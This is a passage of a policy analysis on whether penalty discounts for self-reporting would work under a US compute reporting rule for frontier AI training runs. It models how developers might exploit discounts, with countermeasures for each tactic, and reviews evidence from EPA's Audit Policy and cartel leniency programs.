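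Some managers have the opposite incentive. A general counsel who learns of a false figure may insist on disclosure to protect her own license, whatever the expected cost to the company. The law can strengthen this incentive. Arlen and Kraakman cite a 1989 California statute that makes managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations.

### What sets the chance of detection for a training run

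Nobody has measured p for unreported training runs, and no compute reporting rule like the 2024 proposal has operated in the United States long enough to produce data. But we can identify what would raise or lower p.

If the authority had access to cloud records, it could use them to detect a large run on rented chips, but not one in a developer's own data center.

Staff could reveal a hidden run wherever it takes place. Suppose 30 employees know that a company hid a run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of telling the authority. The chance that at least one reports it is about 45 percent after one year and 70 percent after two. With ten employees, it is 18 percent after one year. Not all employees will calculate what they stand to gain. *Battle for our Souls* (2023) bases its theory of deterrence on psychological evidence that people care about others and make most decisions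 intuitively. An engineer might therefore report a hidden run because she thinks hiding it is wrong. Honest miscounts are harder to expose this way, because there may be nobody who knows about them.

Audits would help if auditors compared a company's reports with its computing logs. An auditor who checked only for a written reporting procedure would probably miss both a hidden run and a miscount. The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside AI companies might notice more, but they would also depend on what staff showed them.

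Suppose, for illustration, that a cloud provider has a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden run, an employee has a 20 percent chance and an auditor has a 25 percent chance, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42 percent, so p is 58 percent. The table compares this case with a run in the developer's own data center and with a miscount there that only two engineers have noticed. Because so few people know about the miscount, the chance of an employee report falls to 4 percent.

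| Violation | Detection probability | Smallest discount that would work | Smallest discount if silence raises the penalty by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run on rented chips | 58% | 42% | 13% |
| Hidden run in the developer's own data center | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Miscount in the developer's own data center | 28% | 72% | 58% |

On these numbers, a 50 percent discount would persuade only the developer with rented chips to come forward. Adding a penalty for silence would also persuade the developer that hid a run in its own data center, but not the one with the miscount. Requiring cloud providers to report large workloads would raise the detection probability only for rented chips, where a modest discount is already enough. The authority would need better audits, stronger whistleblower protection, or a larger discount to get reports from developers with their own data centers.

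## Can a sophisticated company plan a violation around a predictable discount?

A company can plan a violation around a predictable discount if it expects the authority to find the violation eventually but not soon, and if it can keep most of what it gained. The condition r ≤ p applies to a company that has already broken a rule and is deciding whether to confess, but a company can also use the published discount beforehand to work out whether a violation would be profitable.

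### A secret worth $40 million

Suppose a developer wants to hide a covered training run from BIS for 60 days so that competitors don't hear of it, and the secrecy is worth $40 million. The penalty is $1 million a day, the maximum in the general clause of the FRONTIER Act, and it stops accruing after the 60 days, so the full penalty is $60 million. BIS halves the penalty for any company that discloses a run before BIS finds it.

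| Detection probability | Expected penalty for silence | What the company does without a discount | What it does with half off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $54 million | Obeys the rule | Hides the run, then discloses it for $30 million and gains $10 million |
| 60% | $36 million | Hides the run, stays silent and gains $4 million on average | Hides the run, then discloses it and gains $10 million |
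| 30% | $18 million | Hides the run, stays silent and gains $22 million on average | The same |

If the chance of detection is 90 percent, the full penalty would have deterred the company, but the discount removes that deterrent. At 60 percent, the company would have broken the rule anyway, and the discount at least leads it to disclose. At 30 percent, the discount has no effect, because the expected penalty for staying silent is lower than the half penalty the company would pay for disclosing.

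More generally, if the violation is worth B to the company, a discount turns compliance into a violation when

rF < B < pF

A discount makes a planned violation profitable only if the violation is worth more than the discounted penalty but less than the expected penalty for silence. This is possible only if p, the probability of detection, is greater than r, the fraction of the penalty that remains after the discount. A flat discount therefore encourages planned violations mainly where detection is likely. Where detection is unlikely, it does little harm but also prompts few confessions.

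The chance of detection varies a lot between fields. Steptoe considers detection close to certain for systematic false billing in US health care, historically much less likely for foreign bribery, and somewhere in between for export controls and sanctions. In compute reporting, a 50% penalty discount would probably be riskiest for runs on rented chips, if cloud providers had to report large workloads.

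At a detection probability of 90 percent, BIS could offer a smaller discount. A 20 percent discount would reduce the penalty to $48 million. That is less than the $54 million expected cost of silence, so a company that had already hidden a run would still disclose it. It is also more than the secrecy is worth, so planning the violation would be unprofitable. Any discount between 10 and 33 percent would achieve both aims in this example, but BIS would have to guess the value of the secrecy. If it were worth $50 million, the discount would have to stay below 17 percent.

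The company's profit also depends on when BIS finds the run. If BIS finds it on day 30, the company has gained $20 million from secrecy and owes $30 million, so it loses $10 million, the same amount it would have made by reaching day 60 and disclosing. If discovery tends to come around the midpoint, the plan is profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery within the 60 days is below one half. Even if auditors never miss a hidden run, an annual audit on a random date has only a 16 percent chance of catching one within a given 60-day period. Frequent checks may therefore deter such a plan better than a thorough check once a year.

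A company might not need self-disclosure credit. If BIS copied OFAC's cut of 25 to 40 percent for cooperation, a company could stay silent and cooperate only once BIS found the run. With a 40 percent cut and a 90 percent chance of detection, it would expect to pay $32.4 million, again less than the secrecy is worth. With a 25 percent cut, it would expect to pay $40.5 million, so the penalty would only just deter it.

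The cost of an investigation could make a planned violation unprofitable. Steptoe cites Stanford Law School data on publicly disclosed foreign bribery investigations, which last about 39 months on average and cost companies nearly $1.6 million a month, or about $62 million in total before any penalty. But much of this money presumably goes toward finding out what happened, which a company that planned its violation already knows, so the expense would fall more heavily on a company that had just discovered a problem it didn't understand.

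### When leniency makes an offense cheaper

Economists have studied this problem mainly in cartels, where firms secretly agree on prices. Motta and Polo's *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (2003) models an antitrust authority that divides a fixed budget between opening reviews and proving cases. In the model, firms decide whether to form a cartel and, if they do, whether to confess when a review begins.

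In the model, reduced fines lead some firms to form a cartel that the full fine would have deterred, because they can confess and pay less if the authority reviews them. Reduced fines also lead some firms that would have formed a cartel anyway to confess, which interrupts the cartel and frees investigators for other cases.

Which effect matters more depends on the authority's budget. If the budget is large enough to prevent cartels with full fines, the authority should offer no leniency. If it is too small for that but large enough to make conviction a real threat, leniency can be the better choice, and the best reduced fine is zero. If it is very small, leniency also fails, because firms don't fear conviction enough to confess.

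BIS might be in two of these positions at once. Because it would have access to cloud records and at most 15 companies to watch, it could perhaps deter hidden runs on rented chips with full penalties alone. It would need leniency more for runs in developers' own data centers.

Motta and Polo also find that leniency has no effect if it is available only to firms that confess before a review begins. A firm that chose to break the law already knew the risks, and if nothing has changed since then, it has no new reason to confess. This result does not apply to the 60-day plan, because the developer's secret loses its value by day 60. A cartel member that confesses gives up future profits, so it needs a larger discount than Kaplow and Shavell's model implies, but the developer has no such profits left to lose by then.

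#### Colluding and reporting

*On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) calculates how much leniency is too much. In its model, two firms can agree to fix prices and then both report the cartel. Only the first to report gets the discount, and each is equally likely to be first, so each firm saves half the discount on average. Colluding and reporting is cheaper than colluding silently when half the discount, as a share of the fine, is greater than the chance of escaping detection.

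If the authority detects 90 percent of cartels, any discount above 20 percent is excessive by this test. If it detects 30 percent, a discount would be excessive only above 140 percent, where the authority would forgive the whole fine and also pay the informant a reward. The best discount in the model is somewhat lower than this limit and also falls as detection improves. For firms that value next period's profit at 80 percent of this period's, the best discount is 100 percent of the fine when the authority detects 40 percent of cartels and about 17 percent when it detects 90 percent.

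Chen and Rey compare their prediction with a laboratory experiment by Hinloopen and Soetevent, in which the chance of detection was 40 percent. When the first informant paid nothing and the other player paid in full, nobody colluded and reported. When two players who both reported each got a 90 percent discount, more than 70 percent of the subjects colluded and reported in every period. The experiment shows that people can spot an overgenerous discount, but not how often companies would exploit one, because players in a laboratory have no careers or reputations to protect.

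The benefit that Chen and Rey find depends on giving the discount only to the first informant. If every firm that reports gets the discount, the best policy in their model is to offer none. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, describes leniency as a way to get firms to help convict their former partners. A developer that hides its own run has no partner to betray and no rival for the discount. The discount would therefore do little to deter it, so the case for giving it credit has to rest on other benefits, such as earlier information and lower enforcement costs.

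Personal penalties make a planned violation less attractive. Chen and Rey quote the competition lawyer Wouter Wils, who imagined firms taking turns to report each other's cartels. Wils thought this was very unlikely where individuals could go to prison, but might work where only companies paid fines. A compute reporting rule that imposed only civil penalties on companies would likewise be easier to exploit than one that also penalized individuals.

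### Tactics and the conditions that answer them

A company can take advantage of a credit without planning the whole violation in advance, by choosing when to disclose, how much, and to whom.

#### Waiting until the secret has lost its value

In the 60-day example, each day of secrecy is worth about $667,000 to the company but adds only $500,000 to the discounted penalty, so the company has no reason to disclose on day 10 if it can wait until day 60.

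The usual answer is to require prompt disclosure, but prosecutors have applied this requirement loosely. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) cites a Justice Department official who said in 2023 that most disclosures within about six months had counted as timely. It also describes the chemical company Albemarle, which disclosed about nine months after obtaining evidence of misconduct. That was too late for self-disclosure credit, but Albemarle still received a 45 percent reduction for its cooperation and remediation. With the same reduction, the developer in the example would pay $33 million and gain $7 million.

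A short deadline that started when the company first knew about the violation would defeat the plan, because a company that hides a run on purpose knows from the first day. But it would also discourage some disclosures. If the limit were 30 days and a company's lawyers took 40 days to confirm a miscount, the company would have nothing left to gain by reporting it.

Disgorgement takes away the profit from the violation. If the company had to give up the $40 million as well as pay the discounted penalty, disclosure would cost it $70 million and the plan would lose money. Hogan Lovells' *Closing the gap* (2026) observes that under the Justice Department's policy, disgorgement and restitution will often be much larger than the reduced fine.

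But disgorgement also makes confession less attractive to a company that has already hidden a run. Getting caught would then cost $100 million, so disclosing at a cost of $70 million would be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were at least 70 percent, up from 50 percent. A company that made an honest miscount usually has little profit to give up, so disgorgement would hardly affect its decision. The difficulty with disgorgement is estimating how much 60 days of secrecy were worth.

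#### Confessing to a small error to protect a larger one

Suppose the developer also undercounted a different run, with a penalty of $2 million, and discloses that error to reduce the penalty to $1 million. If BIS takes the disclosure as a sign of honesty and skips an audit, the chance that it finds the hidden run might fall from 90 to 60 percent. The expected penalty for the hidden run would then fall from $54 million to $36 million, and hiding it would become profitable even after the company paid the $1 million.

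To defeat this tactic, BIS would have to keep auditing companies that confess, which would use up some of the savings from self-reporting.

BIS allows 180 days to complete an export disclosure, which creates a similar weakness. A company could report a small problem first and wait until near the deadline to decide whether it also needed to report a large one, which would still count as disclosed on the day of the first notice.

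A completeness condition would take away credit for the small error if the company knowingly left out a related violation. If the condition also covered violations the company had not yet found, it could lead honest companies to delay their first notice until they had checked every run, for fear of losing all credit over a second miscount. Steptoe warns that disclosing early already commits a company to providing facts it does not yet have.

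#### Choosing the most lenient agency

The federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan, known as SDNY after the Southern District of New York, launched its own, unusually generous self-disclosure program for financial crimes on February 24, 2026. According to Boies Schiller Flexner (2026), the program dropped most of the aggravating factors that could disqualify a company. Ropes & Gray (2026) report that qualifying companies would pay no criminal fine or forfeiture if they made reasonable best efforts to compensate everyone they had injured. Another law firm titled its summary *SDNY to become haven for corporate declinations through new voluntary self-disclosure program* (2026).

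Hiding a training run would not normally be a financial crime, so the program would not have covered it. But the program's terms show what a developer might look for. A hidden run has no obvious victim to compensate, so a company that disclosed one on those terms could keep the whole $40 million.

The Justice Department's policy of March 10 replaced the program after two weeks. Hogan Lovells writes that differences between the department's offices had forced companies into difficult choices about where to disclose, and that the new policy is meant to discourage forum-shopping. The policy requires disgorgement everywhere and generally gives no self-disclosure credit to companies that disclose only to a regulator or a state.

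A single policy prevents companies from shopping for better terms, but it also removes the most generous terms, so some companies that would have disclosed under them may now stay silent. A company could also lose credit by going to the wrong office. The department reduced that risk by accepting a good-faith disclosure to one of its offices even if another takes over the case. Compute reporting would need a similar rule if a federal regulator, prosecutors and several states all had a claim to the same disclosure. Choosing a lenient state would help a developer only if its settlement there also reduced what it owed the other authorities.

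#### Avoiding knowledge

A company that never checks its totals can truthfully say it disclosed an error as soon as it learned of it. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) describe compute that a company could leave out to keep its count low, such as compute spent on discarded versions of a model or on a larger "teacher" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. They also warn that a developer could release a partly trained model openly and then exclude it from the count as a free public resource.

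One recommendation is to require developers to produce an itemized report that auditors can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. A developer that had to list its teacher models could not easily claim later that it had never thought about them. But each extra item is another chance to make a mistake, so honest companies would have more errors to disclose.

An authority could also count the disclosure deadline from when the company should have known about the error, as the two House bills do for incident reports. This removes the advantage of not looking for errors. But a company that discovers an old miscount might find that its deadline passed a year ago, and it would have no reason to report the miscount.

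#### Racing a whistleblower

Some companies may prepare a disclosure and send it only if an employee complains. Andrews and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which kinds of cases they would disclose, such as certain whistleblower reports. This advice is sensible for a company that may discover a crime in the future, but it would also suit one that is already hiding a violation.

Suppose the detection probability is 30 percent, and two thirds of that risk comes from employees who would complain internally before going to the government. If an internal complaint gives the company time to disclose at half price, as the Justice Department's 120-day rule could, its expected penalty falls from $18 million to $12 million:

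(0.1 × $60 million) + (0.2 × $30 million) = $12 million

The discount now works as insurance for a company that intends to stay silent. The authority could prevent this by giving the extra time only to companies whose managers first learned of the violation from the complaint, but proving what managers knew would take work. Abolishing the extra time would be simpler but would also penalize honest managers. Before August 2024, according to Andrews and colleagues, a disclosure did not count as voluntary if it followed a whistleblower's threat to go to the government. Managers who first heard of a crime through such a threat had already lost their chance of the best outcome.

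#### Refusing credit for willful or repeated violations

The simplest response to the 60-day plan is to give no credit for deliberate violations. If the probability of detection is 90 percent, this restores full deterrence. But a company that has already hidden a run would pay $60 million if it confessed and an average of $54 million if it stayed silent, so it keeps the run hidden. The company also has a strong reason to describe a deliberate violation as a miscount. Prosecutors could not adopt this exclusion without abandoning their own self-disclosure policy, because the export and sanctions crimes they prosecute generally require willfulness.

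Refusing credit to repeat offenders has a similar drawback. In Chen and Rey's model, it makes leniency completely ineffective, because cartel members can report once, collect the discount and then collude again, knowing that none of them can gain by reporting a second time. A lone developer has no partners, but it too would lose its reason to disclose a second violation. Andrews and colleagues write that an earlier Justice Department policy may have discouraged repeat offenders from coming forward by capping their reduction at 25 percent.

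Chen and Rey find that closer supervision works better. If the authority watches a former cartel closely enough to prevent collusion for some time, reporting becomes a less attractive strategy, and the authority can safely offer larger discounts. Close supervision should be practical under a compute reporting rule because the rule covers so few companies. SDNY's program included a version of it, requiring companies for three years to report any credible evidence of further crimes.

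### Should the discount be predictable?

The Justice Department argues that companies come forward when they can predict the result. In the department's announcement of the March 2026 policy, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche said well-intentioned businesses know that "they will be rewarded" for disclosing, cooperating and fixing the problem. Jay Clayton, who led SDNY when it announced its program, said that companies that do the right thing "should know where they stand."

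Defense lawyers tend to agree. Andrews and colleagues write that before 2016, companies that disclosed foreign bribery could hope for leniency but had no assurance of it. The 2023 policy offered a presumption of declination, but in cases with aggravating circumstances it required "immediate" disclosure and "extraordinary" cooperation without defining either. Andrews and colleagues think the firm commitment in the 2025 version made outcomes more predictable. Steptoe is less convinced, because prosecutors still decide whether a company has cooperated and remediated well enough.

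Critics of corporate leniency object to promising it in advance. Rick Claypool, a researcher at the consumer group Public Citizen, complained in 2023 that the department was promising to "reward corporate criminals that self-report misconduct with declinations." According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Rick Claypool on No Publicity Declinations for Major Corporate Crime Cases*, he also found that the department did not consistently disclose its declinations. An unpublished declination would spare a company bad publicity, one of the few consequences it can't calculate in advance. Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, has criticized the department for declining to prosecute companies in exchange for promises not to break the law again.

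Claypool (2023) pointed out in Senate testimony that federal prosecutors charged 304 corporations in 2000, three times the recent number. That decline began long before 2016, when the department introduced its first formal self-disclosure program for foreign bribery, so the policies that grew out of that program can't have started it. A fall in prosecutions also doesn't show whether companies are committing more crimes. The critics have a stronger argument in Motta and Polo's model, where a company that expects leniency can treat the reduced penalty as a cost of doing business.

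A vague discount would do little to deter such a company. Suppose BIS were equally likely to take off 25 or 75 percent. The developer in the 60-day example would pay either $45 million or $15 million and still gain $10 million on average. A frontier developer can afford that gamble. A smaller company, or a cautious lawyer deciding whether to report an honest mistake, would probably worry more about the uncertainty. The Justice Department's move from a fixed 75 percent to a range of 50 to 75 percent would not deter the developer either, because even a 50 percent reduction leaves the violation profitable.

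It would be better to make the discount predictable for companies that meet the conditions, and to choose conditions that a planned violation can't meet. The authority can also provide some certainty after a company comes forward. Paul, Weiss note that under the 2026 policy, prosecutors are to tell companies as soon as practicable whether they are eligible, and to explain in each agreement why the company received the cooperation credit it did. Those explanations will help honest companies judge what to expect, but companies planning a violation can also use them.

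Even a firm promise may not last. Hogan Lovells warns that a new administration can change the Justice Department's policy, and SDNY's terms disappeared after two weeks. A company that plans to hide a run for 60 days takes a small risk that the discount will disappear before it confesses, but the risk would be much larger over several years.

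## What happened where governments offered credit for self-reporting?

Where governments have offered credit, companies have usually reported more of their own violations, but most of those violations seem to have been minor. The evidence that companies also broke fewer rules is weaker. It comes mainly from air pollution in the United States and from price-fixing cartels, and some of it conflicts.

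A policy of giving credit for self-reporting can produce more disclosures, more serious disclosures or fewer violations, and it can achieve any one of these without the others. Authorities mostly publish the number of disclosures, which they can get by counting the reports they receive.

### Why disclosure counts can mislead

A violation enters the count only if it happened, the company found it and the company chose to report it. The number of disclosures is therefore the number of violations multiplied by the share that companies find and by the share of those that they report. In this invented example, disclosures rise from 10 to 18 for three quite different reasons:

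| What changed | Violations | Share that companies find | Share of those they report | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 | 40% | 25% | 10 |
| Companies report more of what they find | 100 | 40% | 45% | 18 |
| Companies break more rules | 180 | 40% | 25% | 18 |
| Companies check more, report more and comply better | 60 | 60% | 50% | 18 |

An authority that sees only the last column can't tell these cases apart. A successful policy could lower the number of disclosures, because a company that obeys the rule has no violations to disclose. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, adds that some companies may respond to a credit by checking and correcting more without disclosing anything, so disclosures alone can't show whether a policy works.

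The trend can also depend on what the authority counts. According to EPA's *FY25 Annual Report Enforcement and Compliance* (2026), the agency received 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners in fiscal 2025, covering violations at 957 facilities. Stafford counted 431 disclosures in 2001, covering at least 1,158 facilities. The number of disclosures was therefore 25 percent higher in 2025, but they covered 17 percent fewer facilities. The comparison is rough because the 2001 figure may not include new-owner agreements.

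To learn whether violations fell, researchers need a measure that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to confess, such as accidents, random inspections or prices.

### EPA's Audit Policy

Much of the research on self-reporting concerns the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the early 1990s, several companies reported emissions they had discovered themselves and received large fines. Some states responded by keeping companies' internal audits out of court or granting immunity to companies that disclosed. EPA considered such laws too generous and issued its own Audit Policy in 1995, which it revised in 2000. The revised version is still in use, according to JD Supra's *How EPA’s Audit Policy Can Benefit Compliance Focused Businesses*, and the agency published updated guidance on it in 2021.

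An EPA penalty has an economic benefit part, which recovers whatever the company saved or gained by breaking the rule, and a gravity part, which punishes the violation according to its seriousness. EPA waives the gravity part if the company finds the violation through a systematic audit or compliance program, discloses it within 21 days, generally corrects it within 60 days, prevents a recurrence and cooperates. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the remaining conditions, EPA cuts the gravity part by 75 percent.

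The company still owes the economic benefit of the violation, so it can't profit by breaking the rule and then confessing. According to Mondaq's *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation Under the Trump Administration*, EPA may waive that penalty too if the amount is insignificant. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm and repeats of a similar violation at the same facility within three years.

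EPA also gives no credit for violations that a company finds through a process the law requires. This condition would cause trouble in compute reporting, because if a rule made developers log and total their operations, a miscount that came to light in that total would not qualify.

#### Mostly paperwork

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the roughly 3,400 violations disclosed in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999 with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement in the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations but only 17 percent of those EPA found. More than half of the disclosed violations fell under a single statutory section, which requires companies to notify authorities about hazardous chemicals on their sites.

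The disclosed violations also looked less serious, judging by the penalties EPA proposed before any reduction. The average was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in its court cases. Even among violations of the same legal section, the disclosed ones usually had lower proposed penalties.

A few big cases can dominate such figures. Three of the 137 cases accounted for 1,493 of the 3,400 violations. In one of them, EPA counted 511 violations by the telephone company GTE, which had failed to tell authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid at 229 sites. Ten other telecommunications companies then settled 1,300 more violations under the policy, again mostly reporting failures.

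Pfaff and Sanchirico had to classify many of the disclosed violations themselves from paper files, and about half of the penalties were missing from the ordinary enforcement records. The comparison group also depends on what EPA looked for, so paperwork failures would be underrepresented if inspectors concentrated on emissions. But the gap between 91.5 and 17 percent is probably too wide for these problems to explain.

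The result is more encouraging for compute reporting than it first appears, because the violation there is itself a failure to report. EPA's experience suggests that companies will disclose such failures, sometimes many at once. It gives less reason to expect disclosure from a company that hid a training run because secrecy was valuable.

The structure of EPA's penalties may explain the difference. GTE had gained only $52,264 by not reporting its batteries, while the gravity part of its penalty was $2.38 million. By disclosing, it avoided 98 percent of the total. Under the condition r ≤ p, GTE had reason to disclose if it thought EPA had more than about a 2 percent chance of finding the batteries. A factory that had saved millions by not installing pollution controls would have to pay those millions back even if it disclosed, so it would have reason to disclose only if it thought detection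 was much more likely.

An EPA-style credit would therefore suit an honest miscount, which brings little benefit. For the 60-day secret worth $40 million, the credit would cancel the $60 million penalty but take back the $40 million, so the company would make no profit from the plan. Being caught would cost $100 million, so disclosure would be cheaper than silence if the chance of detection were above 40 percent. However, the company would struggle to claim that it had discovered its own deliberate violation in an audit.

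Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations. Reporting failures may be cheaper for a company to find than illegal emissions, and confessing to emissions can expose it to private lawsuits. Some companies might also disclose small violations to distract EPA from larger ones, hoping that it would then inspect them less.

#### Who came forward

Very few companies used the policy. Stafford studied about 631,000 facilities regulated under the hazardous waste laws and found that 325 of them disclosed a violation in 2001. Inspectors visited about 3 percent of the facilities that year and found violations at roughly a third of those they visited. Inspectors choose facilities they suspect, so the violation rate at the other facilities was presumably lower. But even if it was only a tenth as high, about 20,000 facilities would have been in violation, and fewer than 2 percent of them disclosed it.

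Facilities that regulators watched closely were more likely to disclose violations. Stafford estimated that a typical facility with a recent violation on its record had a 0.22 percent chance of disclosing in 2001, compared with 0.01 percent for one with a clean record. Facilities that no inspector had visited for five years disclosed less often. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also cite earlier research, including their own, that linked disclosure to recent inspections and enforcement actions. This fits the theory that companies disclose when they expect to be caught, and it implies that an authority can't replace inspections with generous penalty discounts.

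*Corporate Self Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found that inspections and enforcement did not appear to increase use of the Audit Policy, although large companies used it more than small ones. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that EPA had caught in the same period. This comparison group may explain the conflicting results. Companies that had been caught had probably been inspected more than ordinary companies, which would make it harder to see whether inspections encouraged disclosure.

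In states that granted civil immunity to companies that disclosed, Stafford found that a typical facility's chance of disclosing roughly doubled, though only from about 0.02 to 0.04 percent. State laws that only kept internal audits out of court had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence that Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act might not increase reporting, since it would restrict the use of incident reports as evidence but offer no reduction in penalties. The comparison is imperfect because the state laws protected audit documents, while the bill would protect the report itself.

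#### Fewer inspections afterward

Companies that disclosed were also inspected less often, a benefit the policy did not promise. Stafford estimated that disclosing in 2001 cut a facility's chance of an inspection in 2002 by about four-fifths on average. For a typical facility with a poor record, the chance fell from 15.3 percent to less than 0.1 percent. She calls this an "enforcement holiday" and warns that a facility could use it to commit more serious violations.

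Toffel and Short found a smaller reduction under the Clean Air Act, where facilities that disclosed violations then received 17 percent fewer inspections than similar facilities that had not. They matched 688 disclosing facilities with the others by industry and by inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years, for a total sample of 19,986.

The two analyses differ on which facilities benefited. In Stafford's data, facilities with poor records gained the most. In Toffel and Short's, facilities with clean records received 23 percent fewer inspections, and those with recent violations saw no measurable reduction. Hazardous waste and air pollution inspections are separate programs, and their regulators may have reacted differently. Stafford also had only 325 disclosing facilities and looked just one year ahead. Individual inspectors' views varied too. One told Toffel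 and Short that she would be less suspicious of a facility that had disclosed, while another said he would be more suspicious.

Neither analysis shows that companies disclosed small violations in order to hide large ones, but both suggest that the tactic could have worked.

#### Did the disclosers pollute less?

The best evidence on actual behavior comes from Toffel and Short's count of accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills from ruptured tanks. Regular internal audits could plausibly prevent these. Facilities that disclosed a violation had previously averaged 1.7 releases a year. After disclosure, their releases fell by about 0.35 a year, or 20 percent, relative to the matched group.

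Only facilities with clean records showed a clear improvement, with releases falling by 23 percent. At facilities with recent violations, the estimated fall was 7 percent, which could easily have been chance. In the published version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) report that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their legal compliance and environmental performance.

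The facilities reported the releases themselves, so the measure depends partly on their candor. But a company that had become more candid would probably report more accidental releases, which makes the fall more convincing. These companies may also have already decided to improve, which is harder to rule out. A new plant manager might order an audit, disclose what it found and replace the leaking tanks without caring about the discount. Toffel and Short compared facilities with similar enforcement records, but they could not match them on the quality of their managers.

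Even if the credit caused none of the improvement, a regulator could still use disclosures to judge which companies to trust. Toffel and Short argue that disclosing a violation is a more reliable signal than joining a voluntary program, because disclosure is risky for the company. In their results, the signal was reliable only when combined with a clean record. Regulators enforcing a new compute reporting rule would have no such records in its first few years.

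Other results are less favorable. Among 178 chemical facilities, later trends in toxic emissions were about the same whether or not a facility had used the Audit Policy. Formal enforcement actions were the best predictor of a reduction. That sample was much smaller, and total emissions depend on production as well as care, so a modest effect on accidents might not have shown up.

The conditions around a credit may matter as much as the credit itself. In *Virtue or Else* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Short describes later research in which companies that promised to police themselves complied better only under certain conditions, and monitoring them worked better than warning them.

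Many self-reporting programs never produce evidence of this kind. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2004 that the Federal Aviation Administration had no formal national evaluation of its Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which began in 1975. A compute reporting authority could collect such evidence by auditing a few randomly chosen training runs each year from the start, including runs at companies that had reported nothing wrong. With so few companies, a trend would take years to see, but without those audits the authority would have nothing to compare its disclosure counts with.

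### Leniency for cartels

Andrews and colleagues note that the US Justice Department introduced a leniency program for cartels in 1978 and substantially revised it in 1993. The first member to report a cartel and cooperate fully can avoid prosecution. Applications rose sharply after the revision, and many other countries adopted similar programs.

The surge doesn't show that cartels became rarer, and researchers can't check by counting cartels, because they see only the ones authorities discover. They can instead look at how discoveries change over time. If leniency helps authorities find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after it begins. If it also deters firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall, because fewer cartels are left to find.

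Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, built a model that makes predictions of this kind and tested it on every US cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years. The results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence after the 1993 revision. This interpretation depends on the model, since discoveries could also have fallen because the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

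The European evidence is weaker. Brenner studied European Union cartel cases from 1990 to 2003 and did not find that the EU's 1996 leniency program had made collusion harder. The EU revised the program significantly in 2002, too late for his data to show much of the effect.

*Busted Now What* looks at profits rather than detected cartels. Successful price-fixing widens the gap between firms' prices and their costs, so the gap should shrink if cartels break up. Sixty-three countries passed leniency laws in different years between 1993 and 2011, which let the researchers compare firms before and after each law. The gross margins of affected firms fell by 6 percentage points. This is some of the strongest evidence that leniency can reduce violations, because it doesn't require anyone to confess. But a country that passes a leniency law may also raise fines or hire more investigators around the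 same time, which could account for part of the fall.

In laboratory experiments, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. Volunteers act as firms, decide whether to fix prices and can then report one another. Leniency has generally reduced the number of cartels that form. But in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices, so harm did not always fall in proportion to the number of violations. The result also depends on the terms of leniency, as the overgenerous discount in Hinloopen and Soetevent's experiment showed.

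#### Confessing under pressure

Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 percent of leniency applications to the Justice Department arrived after it had opened an investigation, although officials often describe leniency as a way to uncover cartels that nobody suspected. The estimate fits Motta and Polo's model, in which leniency works only if firms can still claim it once a review has begun.

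If a compute-reporting authority gave credit only for disclosures made before it knew of the violation, it would exclude most confessions of the kind that cartel leniency has produced. Some of these could still earn a smaller credit for cooperation.

Leniency may also draw investigators away from other work. Most theoretical and experimental research assumes that an authority keeps looking for cartels as hard as before, but officials processing confessions may open fewer cases of their own. Pfaff and Sanchirico raise the same concern about EPA, which must handle every minor violation a company reports. A developer that sent BIS a long list of trivial errors could divert its staff in a similar way.

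#### No partner to outrun

Results from cartels apply poorly to a lone AI developer, because the developer has no partner that might confess first. If the penalty is $20 million, the chance of detection is 10 percent and disclosure halves the penalty, a developer stays silent, because silence costs it $2 million on average and disclosure costs $10 million.

Now suppose that a cartel member faces the same penalty and thinks there is an even chance that its partner will confess. If the partner does, the member pays $20 million. If not, it still has a 10 percent chance of being caught. Its expected cost of silence is

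(0.5 × $20 million) + (0.5 × 0.1 × $20 million) = $11 million

The member would now confess for a 50 percent discount, even though the authority is no better at finding violations. Its partner can make the same calculation, so each has more reason to fear that the other will confess. Offering full immunity to whoever confesses first strengthens the incentive to confess quickly.

An engineer or a cloud provider that might report a hidden run puts some of the same pressure on a developer, but an outsider who did nothing wrong has no penalty to escape by reporting first. The closest match to a cartel would be a developer and a cloud provider that had agreed to hide a run. In that case, an authority could reasonably offer complete leniency to whichever reported the other first.

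### Export controls and corporate crime

Figures from export enforcement are closer in subject to compute reporting, since BIS would have run the 2024 rule, but they are much weaker evidence. In June 2022, BIS began handling minor disclosures on a fast track. In April 2023, Matthew Axelrod, then its head of export enforcement, announced a penalty for deliberate nondisclosure, which BIS wrote into its regulations in 2024. In the announcement, published by the trade newsletter WTTL, he acknowledged that the total number of disclosures had not materially changed since the fast track began. He wanted more disclosures of significant violations, not minor ones.

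BIS received 80 percent more disclosures of serious violations and 33 percent more tips about other companies in fiscal 2023 than in fiscal 2022, according to The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations*.

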